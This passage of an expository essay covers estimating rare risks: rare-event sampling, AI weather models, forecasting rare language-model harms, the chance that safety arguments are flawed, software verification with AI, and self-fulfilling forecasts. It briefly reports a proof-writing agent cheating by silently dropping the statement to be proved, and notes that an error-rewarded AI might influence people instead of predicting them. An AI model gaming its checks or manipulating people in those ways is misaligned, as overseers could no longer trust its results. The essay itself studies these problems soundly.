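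| Annual probability | Event-free years needed to show that the risk is no higher | Simulated years needed to estimate it within 10 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 million |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 100 million |

### Importance sampling and splitting

Two methods reduce the number of simulations needed by making the rare event common and then correcting the estimate for that change. For example, the chance that 20 fair coins all land heads is 1 in 1,048,576, and plain simulation needs about 105 million sets of tosses to estimate it within 10 percent.

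Importance sampling uses biased coins instead. If each coin lands heads 90 percent of the time, all 20 land heads in 0.9²⁰, or about 12.2 percent, of the sets, which is about 122 sets in 1,000. The bias made each of these 122 more likely than with fair coins, so each counts as only (0.5/0.9)²⁰, or 0.00000784, of an occurrence. The estimate is 122 × 0.00000784 / 1,000, or about 1 in 1,045,000, and its typical error is under 9 percent.

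The method can fail without warning if the event can also happen in a way that the bias makes rarer. Suppose we wanted the probability that the coins land either all heads or all tails. This is twice the probability of all heads, but the biased coins would practically never land all tails. The estimate would be about half the right answer, and nothing in the 1,000 sets would reveal the mistake. A forecaster therefore needs a good idea of every important way the disaster could happen.

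Splitting keeps the fair coins but divides the tosses into stages. The first stage simulates 12,800 runs of five tosses, and about 400 of them, or 1 in 32, are all heads. The method discards the rest, copies each survivor 32 times and tosses five more coins for each copy. After four stages, the product of the success rates is (1/32)⁴, or 1 in 1,048,576. Splitting takes 256,000 tosses to get an error of about 10 percent, while plain simulation takes about two billion for the same error.

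In *Conditional Tropical Cyclogenesis Rates via Rare-Event Sampling in a Neural Weather Emulator*, Schreck, Chapman and colleagues (2026) applied splitting to hurricanes in an AI weather model. Each stage was defined by a lower air pressure at the storm's centre, from 1,000 hectopascals down to 975. For 98 starting dates and times in the 2022 Atlantic season, the method needed between 3 and 140 times less computing than plain simulation, with the largest reduction when hurricanes were least likely. Its rates agreed closely with those from plain runs of the same model. That agreement can't reveal errors in the model, which keeps sea temperatures fixed during each forecast.

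### Heat waves too rare to observe

In *Computation of extreme heat waves in climate models*, Ragone, Wouters and Bouchet (2017) brought this kind of algorithm to climate models. They studied seasons in which western Europe averages at least 2°C warmer than normal over 90 days. A plain run of PlaSim, a simplified climate model, produced one such season in 1,000 years.

The team then ran hundreds of copies of PlaSim side by side. At regular intervals, a program scored each copy by how hot Europe had been, cloned the hottest copies with tiny changes and deleted the coolest. This made a history with accumulated heat H more common by a factor proportional to e^(kH). Because the team chose k, they could divide by the same factor afterwards to recover the true odds. They obtained several hundred of the extreme seasons with less computing than the plain run. They also estimated the odds of heat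 waves that occur once in one to ten million years, using about 1,000 simulated years in total.

Scoring runs by their recent heat works for a whole season, but today's temperature is a poor guide to a single week a month from now. Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, tried this score on seven-day heat waves and found nothing hotter than roughly a once-in-a-century event, which falsely suggested a ceiling on the heat. They then replaced the score with forecasts from an AI model trained on 100 years of output from the climate model PlaSim. With 400 runs, they matched the probabilities from 50,000 ordinary runs, even for the rarest events, whereas 400 ordinary runs were accurate only for events that happen at least once in about 50 years. For a once-in-10,000-years heat wave in the US Midwest, the method reduced the computation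 needed more than a hundredfold, though the reduction for France was smaller on one of their two measures.

When the AI model ran alone, it gave wrong odds even for events that occur about once a decade. Its errors didn't bias the combined method's estimates, because PlaSim generated every heat wave and the AI only determined which runs to copy.

Other researchers sample from the AI model directly. *Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Subedi, Reichelt and colleagues, 2026) steered an AI climate model towards hot, dry extremes in the Pacific Northwest. For probabilities from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000, this was 9 to 1,413 times faster than plain sampling. But it estimates the probabilities in the AI model, which may be wrong. *AI Climate Emulators Reproduce Their Parents' Temperature Extremes but Lose Land Memory* (Zhang, 2026) found that such models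 largely reproduce the temperature extremes of the simulation or data they were trained on, including regional biases, which faster sampling can't correct. Lancelin and colleagues likewise leave open how well PlaSim's rare heat waves match real ones.

### When calculating a probability is hard

For some systems, engineers can calculate the probability of failure from the failure probabilities of the parts, without sampling. Suppose a hospital gets electricity by two routes, each made of two power lines in series, and each line fails independently with probability 0.1. A route works only if both its lines work, which has probability 0.9², or 0.81. Both routes therefore fail with probability 0.19², or about 3.6 percent.

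If an engineer connects the midpoints of the two routes with a fifth line, power can cross from one route to the other, and multiplying the two failure rates no longer gives the right answer. The engineer has to consider separately the case where the fifth line works and the case where it fails. In a dense network, the number of cases can double with each added line. Leslie Valiant proved in *The Complexity of Enumeration and Reliability Problems* (1979) that calculating such probabilities exactly is #P-complete, which makes it as hard as computing the permanent of a matrix.

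Some layouts are much easier. *A Survey of Network Reliability and Domination Theory* covers special structures that have fast exact methods. *Computing Network Reliability in Time Polynomial in the Number of Cuts* gives an algorithm that is fast when there are few cuts (sets of lines whose loss separates the two points). In *Counting Problems*, Kontellis (2006) covers another manageable problem, estimating the chance that a network breaks into separate pieces. When that chance is tiny, almost all of it comes from small cuts, which a computer can list.

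Many risk models are Bayesian networks, in which the probability of each event depends on a few other events. For example, a flood barrier's chance of failing might depend on the storm and the last inspection. *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference* (Dagum and Luby, 1997) states that even approximating a probability given a single observation is NP-hard if the network may contain probabilities arbitrarily close to zero.

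Suppose 100 switches are set at random and an alarm sounds only if their settings make a certain logical formula true. Someone hears the alarm and asks whether the first switch is probably on. If only one of the 2¹⁰⁰ settings triggers the alarm, plain sampling will almost certainly never find it. A fast method for answering such questions for every formula would solve the satisfiability problem. *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks* (Dagum and Chavez, 1993) adds that the number of samples needed depends on the unknown probability. That number is infinite if the probability is zero, so even finding out whether it is finite is NP-hard.

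These theorems are less of an obstacle to estimating a one-in-a-million risk in advance. About 100 million simulation runs are enough, however complicated the network is, provided each run is quick. The theorems matter more when a forecaster has to interpret a combination of warning signs that almost never occurs. Even then, fast methods exist for tree-shaped networks, and Dagum and Luby gave a fast sampling method for networks without extreme probabilities.

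### Storms stronger than any in the training data

AI models are fast enough to run huge numbers of simulations, but they may not be able to simulate an unprecedented event realistically. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* They trained FourCastNet, an AI weather model, on data that excluded every moment when a tropical storm had a central pressure below 988 hectopascals (roughly Categories 3 to 5). They then ran it on 20 storms of about Category 5.

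The retrained model forecast ordinary weather as well as before, but it failed on the strongest storms. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, it first predicted that the storm would weaken, and its forecasts never reached the pressure of a Category 5 storm. Nothing in its output signalled a problem. A control model that lost the same amount of data, but none of the strong storms, did fairly well. The training data still contained equally low pressures in storms outside the tropics, but these didn't help, probably because those storms work differently from tropical ones.

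The model did better when the team removed only one ocean's strong storms from the training data. It could then forecast some Category 5 storms in that ocean, apparently by using what it had learned from other oceans. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* describes a similar success with Dubai's unprecedented rainfall in 2024.

FourCastNet is an early model, but *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) found a related weakness in newer ones. It compared three leading AI models with a physics-based one on more than 200,000 local records for heat, cold and wind in 2020. In general, the AI models did better on wind and most also did better on temperature, but the physics-based model was more accurate on the records. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke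 the record, and the models tended to miss the same events.

AI models that produce many possible forecasts have since improved. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* that one such model, FGN, was more accurate than the leading physics-based system at locating about 90 percent of 41 storms in 2025, though it still underestimated peak winds. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes WeatherNext Cyclones, which also learned from a database of past cyclones and forecasts intensity a day or more further ahead than leading operational models. These tests didn't withhold strong storms from training, so they don't show whether the newer models could forecast a storm stronger than any in their training data.

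### Rare behaviour of language models

Developers of language models face a similar problem, because they test a model on thousands of prompts and then release it to users who send billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues estimated how often a model would do something harmful that it had not done in testing. For each test prompt, they measured the probability of the harmful response, even when it was tiny. They then used extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, to extend the trend among the ten riskiest prompts.

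In their formula, the logarithm of the worst prompt's probability shrinks towards zero by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has a one-in-a-million (10⁻⁶) chance of producing the harmful response, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase, the riskiest of 10,000 prompts will have a chance of about 1 in 460, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1 in 60.

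Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000 prompts. For requests about dangerous chemicals and biological agents, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Such forecasts are useful for deciding whether to release a model. However, they covered at most a thousandfold increase in prompts, all from the same source as the test prompts, and attackers who adapt to the model would send prompts from a different source. Lancelin and colleagues also tried extreme value theory on their heat waves. Its range of estimates included the right answer, but for events rarer than about once in 10,000 years, the range was up to four times wider than the one from their own method.

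### The chance that the argument is wrong

Even a precise calculation of a tiny risk may rest on a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, write the true probability of a catastrophe X as

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|¬A) P(¬A).

A safety report gives only the risk of a catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Suppose this risk is one in a billion, the argument has a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one-in-1,000 chance of happening if the argument is flawed. The total risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure, and almost all of it comes from the possible flaw.

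Serious flaws in scientific arguments are common enough to matter when estimating very small risks. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that leading journals get. They also discuss a 1999 analysis that put the risk of a particle collider in New York destroying the Earth below two in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps, and if each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3 percent chance of being flawed.

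That analysis was flawed because it counted the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody would be here to observe the alternative. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected limit on the risk was even lower, at one in a trillion per year. A flawed argument can therefore still have a true conclusion. In the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, however, a flawed model gave the wrong answer. The designers expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons, but the bomb released 15 because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7.

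The formula is hard to apply because, as Ord and colleagues admit, P(X|¬A) is very hard to estimate. If it were one in a billion instead of one in 1,000, a flaw would add almost nothing to the risk. A sensible value is the risk we would have assigned without the argument. That risk may be very low for dropping a pencil, which has no plausible way of destroying the world, but it is harder to estimate for a physics experiment that creates new conditions.

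Extra uncertainty about a one-in-a-billion risk matters because the estimate has almost no room to fall and a lot of room to rise. Some people object that the uncertainty could just as easily lower the risk, which may be true of a moderate estimate. Others object that no activity could ever be judged safe enough, because no argument is certain. Ord and colleagues reply that independent arguments can make the remaining risk acceptably small. If two independent arguments each have a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. But if a tenth of the flaws in one argument also affect the other, that chance rises to about one in 10,000.

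### Whether a superintelligence would escape the problem

Ord and colleagues divide possible flaws into errors of calculation, of the model and of the underlying theory. A superintelligence could almost eliminate calculation errors, for example by checking its mathematics in Lean. But if each kind of error had a one-in-1,000 chance of occurring, this would only reduce the total chance of a flaw from about three in 1,000 to about two.

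A superintelligence would probably build better models than people do and consider mechanisms that they overlook. Errors in theory are harder to rule out by thought alone. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin used the Earth's heat to calculate that it was between 20 and 40 million years old. He didn't know that radioactivity also heats the Earth. A better reasoner might have trusted the result less, but it would have needed new measurements to find the missing heat source.

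A superintelligence whose arguments failed a hundred times less often than ours could justify a risk estimate a hundred times lower, which would be enough for many decisions. It could also check its methods against smaller, more common disasters. Checking its work with many copies of itself would add less assurance than using independent reviewers, because the copies might all miss the same errors, much as the AI weather models missed the same records.

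People would also need a reason to trust a superintelligence's error rate. By the 3/N rule, it would need a track record of about three million checked arguments without a failure to show that fewer than one in a million of its arguments are flawed. It could build such a record on everyday forecasts, but that record may be weak evidence of its reliability on a catastrophe that has never happened.

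## Software flaws: finding one versus proving there are none

A proof can sometimes show that a software failure will never happen, which past data can't do. A program contains all its own rules, and processors follow them very reliably, so people can reason about every input instead of testing a few. But proving that a program has no flaws is usually much harder than finding one.

### One bad input against all inputs

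One failing input is enough to prove that a program has a flaw, but proving that it has none requires showing that it handles every input correctly. If inputs have a fixed length and the program always finishes quickly, deciding whether it has a flaw is an NP problem, and deciding whether it is free of flaws is a coNP problem. Most theorists believe that NP and coNP differ, which is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. If they are right, then in any proof system, some flawless programs have no short proof that they are flawless.

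Testers who can only run the program are in a worse position. If N − 1 of the N possible inputs have passed, the last may still fail, so ruling out a flaw takes all N tests. A quantum computer would need only about √N steps, but theorists have proved that it can't do much better. The table assumes that exactly one input makes the program fail and that an ordinary computer runs a billion tests per second.

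| Input length | Possible inputs | Chance that a trillion random tests find the flaw | Time to test every input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 4.3 billion | Practically certain | 4 seconds |
| 48 bits | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | 1 in 280 | 3 days |
| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 1 in 18 million | 585 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1 in 3.4 × 10²⁶ | 10²² years |

An attacker who searches at random has no better chance of finding the flaw than the tester, but someone who planted it already knows which input triggers it. Reading the code may also reveal that input immediately, for example if one line makes the program fail whenever the input equals a certain number.

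### Rice's theorem

Henry Rice proved in 1953 that no program can read the code of any given program and always determine whether that program has a particular behavioural property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Suppose a checker could always determine whether a program ever deletes a certain file. For any program P, someone could write a second program that simulates P and then deletes the file. The second program deletes the file exactly when P stops, so the checker could be used to determine whether any program stops. This is the halting problem, which no program can solve.

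Rice's theorem applies only to checkers that must give the right answer for every program. A checker can avoid this limit by rejecting every program it can't prove safe. It never approves an unsafe program, but it also rejects some safe ones, which their developers have to rewrite in a form it can handle. The theorem also doesn't apply when inputs and running times are limited, though trying every input could still take far too long.

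### Flaws that AI found in 2026

People often conclude that a program is safe after failing to break it. In 2024 security researchers found several bugs in PHP, the language behind some 70 percent of websites. Nobody could exploit them, so they stayed in the code, as Whittaker (2026) recounts in *PHP had a rough week for security*. In 2026 a team at Calif used AI to build working attacks from two flaws that were more than a decade old.

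The PHP Foundation released emergency patches on 21 October. Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell* that OpenAI said AI had found the flaws before attackers did. But Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that the first attempted attacks came four days before the patches and that many servers run outdated versions of PHP. Whittaker concludes that a wave of mass hacks was largely averted. Six weeks later, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted. It is hard to tell, because a successful defence and a false alarm both leave few hacked websites.

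Finding a flaw and exploiting it are separate skills. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the evidence on both for Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic gave to selected organisations so they could secure their software. On about 15 benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, the model was about seven months ahead of the trend (plausible range 3 to 13 months).

The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. At 21 organisations, publicly recorded serious vulnerabilities were 142 percent above their 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. However, Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for using its models, so some of the rise may reflect more searching rather than better searching. In curl, a heavily audited library for transferring data, Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI infers that earlier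 AI tools had already found everything there that Mythos Preview could find.

Curl may still have flaws. The developer pancake is the only maintainer of radare2, a tool for analysing programs, and had fixed every bug that an OpenAI system found early in the year. In the autumn, Anthropic's scanner reported 372 more, and pancake spotted no false alarms among them (pancake, 2026, *Myths in R2Land*). The project's policy is to fix and disclose known vulnerabilities within 24 hours, which would give pancake less than four minutes for each.

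Reports of flaws are relatively easy to check. Anthropic says reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, examined 1,752 reported flaws that Mythos Preview had rated as serious in open-source software and confirmed that 90.6 percent were real. When a search finds no flaws, reviewers have no comparable result to check.

Comparing two audits can give a rough estimate of how many flaws remain undiscovered. If two independent audits each find 100 flaws, and 50 of the flaws appear in both, each audit seems to catch about half of all the flaws. The total is then about 200, of which 50 are still unknown. But if both audits tend to miss the same flaws, as audits by similar AI models might, the estimate is too low.

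### How a proof covers every input

A proof can use a program's structure to cover every input without testing each one. Suppose a program reads a 64-bit number, divides it by 1,000 and uses the remainder to choose an entry from a table numbered 0 to 999. The remainder is always between 0 and 999, so the program never reads outside the table for any of the 2⁶⁴ possible inputs.

Proofs about loops use an invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and stays true after every pass. If a program copies a message one character at a time and checks for space before each copy, the copied text never exceeds the space. The argument works for messages of any length.

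Other programs lack such an argument. Suppose a program applies the cryptographic function SHA-256 to its 64-bit input and fails if the first 64 bits of the result are all zero. There is roughly a 63 percent chance that some input makes it fail, but nobody knows a much faster way to find out than trying the inputs. Developers who want proofs can avoid such problems when they design a new system, so the theoretical hardness of verification is a smaller obstacle for them than for people who have to accept an existing one.

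The best-known example of such a design is seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls access to memory. Its developers proved in 2009 that its code does only what its specification allows, which rules out crashes and many of the memory errors that attackers use. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying the kernel's 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. The original proof assumed that the compiler, the start-up code, some hand-written machine instructions and the hardware were correct. Later work removed the need to trust the compiler on some processors.

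### Crash-freedom for 123 libraries

AI has made such proofs much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem that began with existing fuzz tests. A fuzz test runs a program on large numbers of automatically generated inputs and checks for failures. The team restated the property each test checks as a claim about every input, and Claude wrote the proofs.

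In a few weeks, the project proved that 239 test entry points in 123 open-source libraries exit normally on every input under 64 megabytes. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the proofs' conditions, which leave many cases unproven.

| What the proofs cover | What they leave open |
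|---|---|
| 239 entry points | Other functions, and other ways of using the same ones |
| Inputs under 64 megabytes | Larger inputs |
| Programs compiled for RISC-V processors | The same code compiled for other processors |
| A single thread and a fixed amount of memory | Errors between threads, or with a different amount of memory |
| A model of the processor and of Linux | Differences between the model and real systems |
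| Crashes, memory errors and failed internal checks | Wrong results that cause none of these |

Claude also found and patched flaws while attempting the proofs. The Russian news site OpenNET, in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), reports hundreds of bugs, all of them missed by fuzzing. Attempting a proof is a good way to find flaws because the step that can't be proved often points to the fault. Where Claude had to change a program, the guarantee covers only the corrected version. Claude couldn't prove some other programs safe at all.

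The 180 million lines of proof that Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* are too many for anyone to read, but people don't need to read them because Rocq, a program similar to Lean, checked every step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that proof writing is an ideal task for language models because the checker rejects any nonsense they produce. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) describes an AI agent that could retry each rejected proof up to 30 times and eventually proved every statement it was given. The team also had to guard against cheating by the agent, such as silently dropping the statement to be proved.

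People still have to check that the proved statement is the one they wanted. In *AlphaProof Code* (2026), Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues at Google DeepMind used AI to prove security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. The 6.5 million lines of proof rest on about 26,000 lines that describe those properties and the processor's behaviour, and a mistake in those lines could make the guarantee worthless.

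Two other projects bring proofs closer to the machines people use. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof about a complete Linux program for x86, the type of processor in many PCs and servers. The proof covers the compiled program, so a faulty compiler can't undermine it. In *Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor against an In-Order Weak-Memory ISA* (2026), AI agents wrote most of a proof about a processor design. The agents also found that one specification allowed behaviour that another ruled out.

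### Errors outside the proof

In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is optimistic about formal verification but doesn't assume that a verified system has no bugs. The compression library zlib shows why. According to a presentation by Lean's developers (Lean, 2026), an AI translated zlib into Lean, a proof checker, and proved that decompressing compressed data returns the original, as long as the data fit within a size limit. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes how fuzzing a verified zlib exposed a memory error in code the proof did not cover, the Lean runtime that Lean programs need to run.

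The zlib theorem also guarantees less than it may seem to. A program that "compresses" and "decompresses" data by copying them unchanged would satisfy it. The theorem also covers only files that the compressor made, so it doesn't establish what happens when an attacker sends a file that no compressor would produce. To rule out these problems, someone has to think of further theorems and prove them.

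The same problem arises with logic bugs, in which software breaks a rule that its developers never wrote down. An online shop might accept an order for minus three books and pay the customer. Nothing crashes, so a proof that the software never crashes would not rule this bug out. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compared four ways of using language models to find such bugs, and the simplest worked best. A model can find some of them by guessing what the developers intended, but proving that there are none requires writing down every intended rule.

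### Why a trusted system must sometimes answer "don't know"

Even with a perfect specification, no system can be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning at the same time. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) proves this using strict definitions. A system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, although it may reply "don't know". It is trusted if people assume, for whatever reason, that it is accurate. It reasons at human level if it has some chance of solving every problem to which a person has a provably correct solution.

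The proof starts with a system A that answers questions about whether programs stop. Someone writes a program D that queries A about whether D itself will ever stop. If A outputs "it never stops", D stops at once. Otherwise D runs forever.

An accurate A can't answer "it never stops", because that answer would make D stop. D therefore runs for ever, so A can't answer "it stops" either and must answer "don't know". Anyone who trusts A can follow this argument and conclude that D never stops. Panigrahy and Sharan turn this into a planning problem by treating each state of the running program as a position, each step as a move and stopping as the goal. No plan reaches the goal, and there is a short proof of this, but A must still answer "don't know".

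The theorem is less damaging to AI than it sounds, because the same construction works against people. If D stopped whenever a mathematician named Alice said that it never would, Alice couldn't give the right answer either, though a colleague could. Likewise, a second AI could answer the question that A can't. Panigrahy and Sharan reply that someone can write a new problem of this kind for any improved system, but they don't argue that humans are better reasoners than AI overall. The human proof also depends on the trust in A being justified, since D may stop if A is inaccurate.

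Deadlines help only partly. For any number of steps T, Panigrahy and Sharan construct a finite search problem with no solution, and a short proof that none exists. A can't answer the problem in slightly fewer than T steps, though it could run the search with more time. They also extend the result to systems that give probabilities and to questions about harm. In the harm version, a program runs A to check whether the program itself is harmless, and does damage only if A answers yes. An accurate A can't answer yes, so the program never does any damage.

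Answering "don't know" does little to reduce safety. If no program may run without A's approval, A blocks one harmless program and still lets no harmful ones through. Ordinary planning problems, such as routing lorries, don't contain a copy of the planner, so the theorem gives no reason to expect "don't know" there. Panigrahy and Sharan suggest that problems that call the system itself may become more plausible as AI systems become more general.

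### Threats without a complete specification

Proofs about physical systems depend on models that are never complete. In 2014 researchers showed that repeatedly reading one row of a memory chip could change bits in neighbouring rows. A software proof that assumes memory keeps its contents doesn't cover this, even if a computer has checked the proof. *Pre-QED* (2026) deals with the related problem of how to specify the environment in which a program runs, and offers its test setups to other researchers as open challenges.

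Engineers can still exclude some physical failures without listing every way they could happen. If a tank holds 1,000 litres and stands in an empty basin that holds 2,000, no leak from the tank can overflow the basin. As with the table of 1,000 entries, the design reduces a huge number of cases to a few facts, here two measurable volumes. The guarantee fails if something outside the model happens, such as rain filling the basin. A superintelligence could design many more systems whose safety depends on a few measurable facts, but most of the physical world is not designed that way.

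Finding a weakness is also slower outside software. A computer can try an input in a fraction of a second and start again if it fails, while a test on a dam or a living organism may take weeks and destroy what it tests. This reduces the attacker's advantage of needing only one success.

Biology is harder to verify than software because nobody has a complete definition of "harmful" that a proof could use. There are about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ DNA sequences of 100 letters, too many to test. Software also has too many inputs to test, but its rules are known exactly, whereas the effect of a DNA sequence depends on the organism it is in and on much else that biologists can't yet calculate. Screening for undescribed viruses has the same problem. A superintelligence might discover rules that reliably identify many dangerous sequences, but it could not prove that it had excluded them all without a model of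 every organism they might affect.

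## People who react to forecasts and countermeasures

Unlike a forecast of an asteroid's path, a forecast of what people will do can change the outcome when it is announced. If a navigation service forecasts light traffic on a road, drivers switch to that road and fill it up. If depositors hear that a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Opponents are even harder to forecast, because they may try to work out the forecast and then do something else.

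### Forecasts that change the outcome

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that this feedback makes economic forecasting impossible. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's summary in *Performative Prediction* (2023), he reasoned that any forecast with enough authority would cause economic activity that changed the outcome and made the forecast wrong.

Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani answered him in 1954, as did Herbert Simon in a paper about elections. They pointed out that a forecaster can allow for people's reaction to the forecast. If publishing a forecast P leads to the outcome R(P), the forecast comes true when P = R(P).

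Suppose candidate A would get 54 percent of the vote if nobody published a forecast. For each point by which a published forecast puts A above 50 percent, half a percent of voters switch to the underdog. Then

R(P) = 54 − 0.5(P − 50).

Publishing a forecast of 54 percent would give A only 52 percent, and publishing 52 would give A 53. A forecast of 52.67 percent would be correct, because A would then get 52.67 percent. If voters instead moved towards the front-runner at the same rate, the correct forecast would be 58 percent. Such reactions may matter in real elections. UCLA Anderson Review describes research in which a fairly small share of voters who wanted to back the winner swayed many results.

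A correct forecast always exists if R has no jumps. On a graph of R(P) against P, forecasts that come true lie on the diagonal from (0, 0) to (100, 100). The curve starts on or above the diagonal, because A can't get less than 0 percent, and ends on or below it, because A can't get more than 100. An unbroken curve must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this result to many quantities at once, such as the prices of all the goods in a market.

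If A's support jumps when a published forecast crosses some threshold, there may be no forecast that comes true, as Scriven (1965) showed in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*. Suppose 6 percent of the electorate want A to have a respectable result but not to win, and they switch as soon as a forecast puts A above 50 percent. A then gets 48 percent after any such forecast and 54 percent after a forecast of 50 or less, so no forecast comes true. If only 3 percent would switch, a forecast of 51 percent would be correct. Scriven thought a jump at 50 percent plausible because the predicted winner changes there.

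Real voters would probably not all react at the same point. If the 6 percent switched gradually as the forecast rose from 50 to 51, the curve would have no jump and a forecast of 50.57 would be correct. But an error of 0.1 points in the forecast would then move the vote by 0.6 points, so the forecaster would need to know the voters' reactions very precisely.

Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, makes a similar criticism of Grunberg and Modigliani. Their forecaster has to know the whole function R, including how far people believe the forecast. When people copy what they expect others to do, as in a bank run, either a forecast of a run or a forecast of calm can come true if people believe it, so the forecaster needs credibility more than knowledge. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a correct public forecast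 may not exist even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data. Morgenstern was wrong that public forecasts must fail, but the proof that a correct one can exist doesn't provide a practical way to find it.

Keeping a forecast secret avoids the problem only if the forecaster doesn't visibly act on it. In one of Scriven's examples, an insurance agent refuses to cover a driver with a terrible record. The driver infers that the agent expects another accident, drives more carefully and doesn't have one.

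### When retraining settles down

Machine-learning systems often influence the people whose behaviour they predict. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges more interest to borrowers it rates as risky, which makes them more likely to default. The usual remedy is to retrain the model on new data, but the new model changes behaviour again.

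Suppose the default rate among a group of borrowers is 10 percent plus half of the rate the bank forecasts. A forecast of 10 percent leads to a rate of 15 percent. If the bank retrains its model and forecasts 15 percent, the rate rises to 17.5 percent. Another round of retraining raises it to 18.75 percent, and further rounds bring it closer to 20. A forecast of 20 percent is stable because the actual rate then matches it.

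Perdomo and colleagues prove a general condition for this. Let ε be how far the data can shift when the model's parameters change by one unit, γ how sharply the model's error curves upwards around its minimum, and β how strongly a change in the data can alter the slope of that error. Retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β,

and each round multiplies the remaining distance by at most εβ/γ, which is one half in the bank example. If people react more strongly than this, retraining can fail. A pollster who kept republishing the latest result to the voters who switch between 50 and 51 percent would soon see A's vote swing between 48 and 54 percent for ever.

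A stable forecast, one that is still correct after people react to it, doesn't always have the smallest average error. Suppose an event's chance is 70 percent plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50 percent. A forecast of 75 percent is then correct. A forecast of 83 percent is too high, since it raises the true chance only to about 77 percent, but its average squared error is slightly lower (0.183 instead of 0.188) because more certain outcomes are easier to predict. Rewarding an AI system only for low error could therefore encourage it to influence people instead of predicting what they will do.

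The same theory now covers AI models trained on text that earlier models wrote. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) relates its results on language models to those of Perdomo and colleagues and cites evidence that repeated training on generated text can make rarer kinds of text disappear.

### Opponents who toss a coin

In the game of matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. A player who decides by tossing a fair coin will win half the time on average, however intelligent the opponent is. If a player chooses at random among n equally likely options, nobody can predict the choice correctly more than 1/n of the time on average.

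People who choose in their heads are easier to beat because they fall into patterns. In the 1950s, David Hagelbarger and Claude Shannon built simple machines at Bell Laboratories that detected these patterns and won more than half of their games against people. A superintelligence would presumably win more often still, but it would have no advantage over a person who chose by flipping a coin.

Scriven applied this to a missile attack. Suppose an attacker will strike one of two cities, and a defender who puts all its defences around the right one has a 75 percent chance of stopping the attack. If the attacker chooses at random, the defender guesses right half the time and succeeds 37.5 percent of the time. If the attacker chooses at random among five cities, that falls to 15 percent. A superintelligent defender couldn't guess the city any better, though it might build defences for all five.

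### Whether a person can defeat any predictor

Scriven also argued that some people would be unpredictable even without a coin. In his example, a woman must turn left or right and wants above all to prove a predictor wrong. She knows everything the predictor knows and has time to repeat its calculation before she moves. If the data implied that she would turn left, she would work this out and turn right. The data must therefore either contain a mistake or imply nothing about her choice. Reversing the prediction doesn't help, because she can repeat that step too. Panigrahy and Sharan's program, which stops only if an AI system answers that the program will never stop, works in much the same way.

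Scriven concluded that psychologists could never know enough to predict everything other psychologists do. Lewis and Richardson replied in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966) that he had assumed without argument that both the predictor and the person being predicted could finish their calculations. The predictor has to work through the other person's reasoning, which includes calculating what the predictor will conclude. That person in turn has to work through the predictor's reasoning. If each needs a million steps more than the other uses, they can't both finish.

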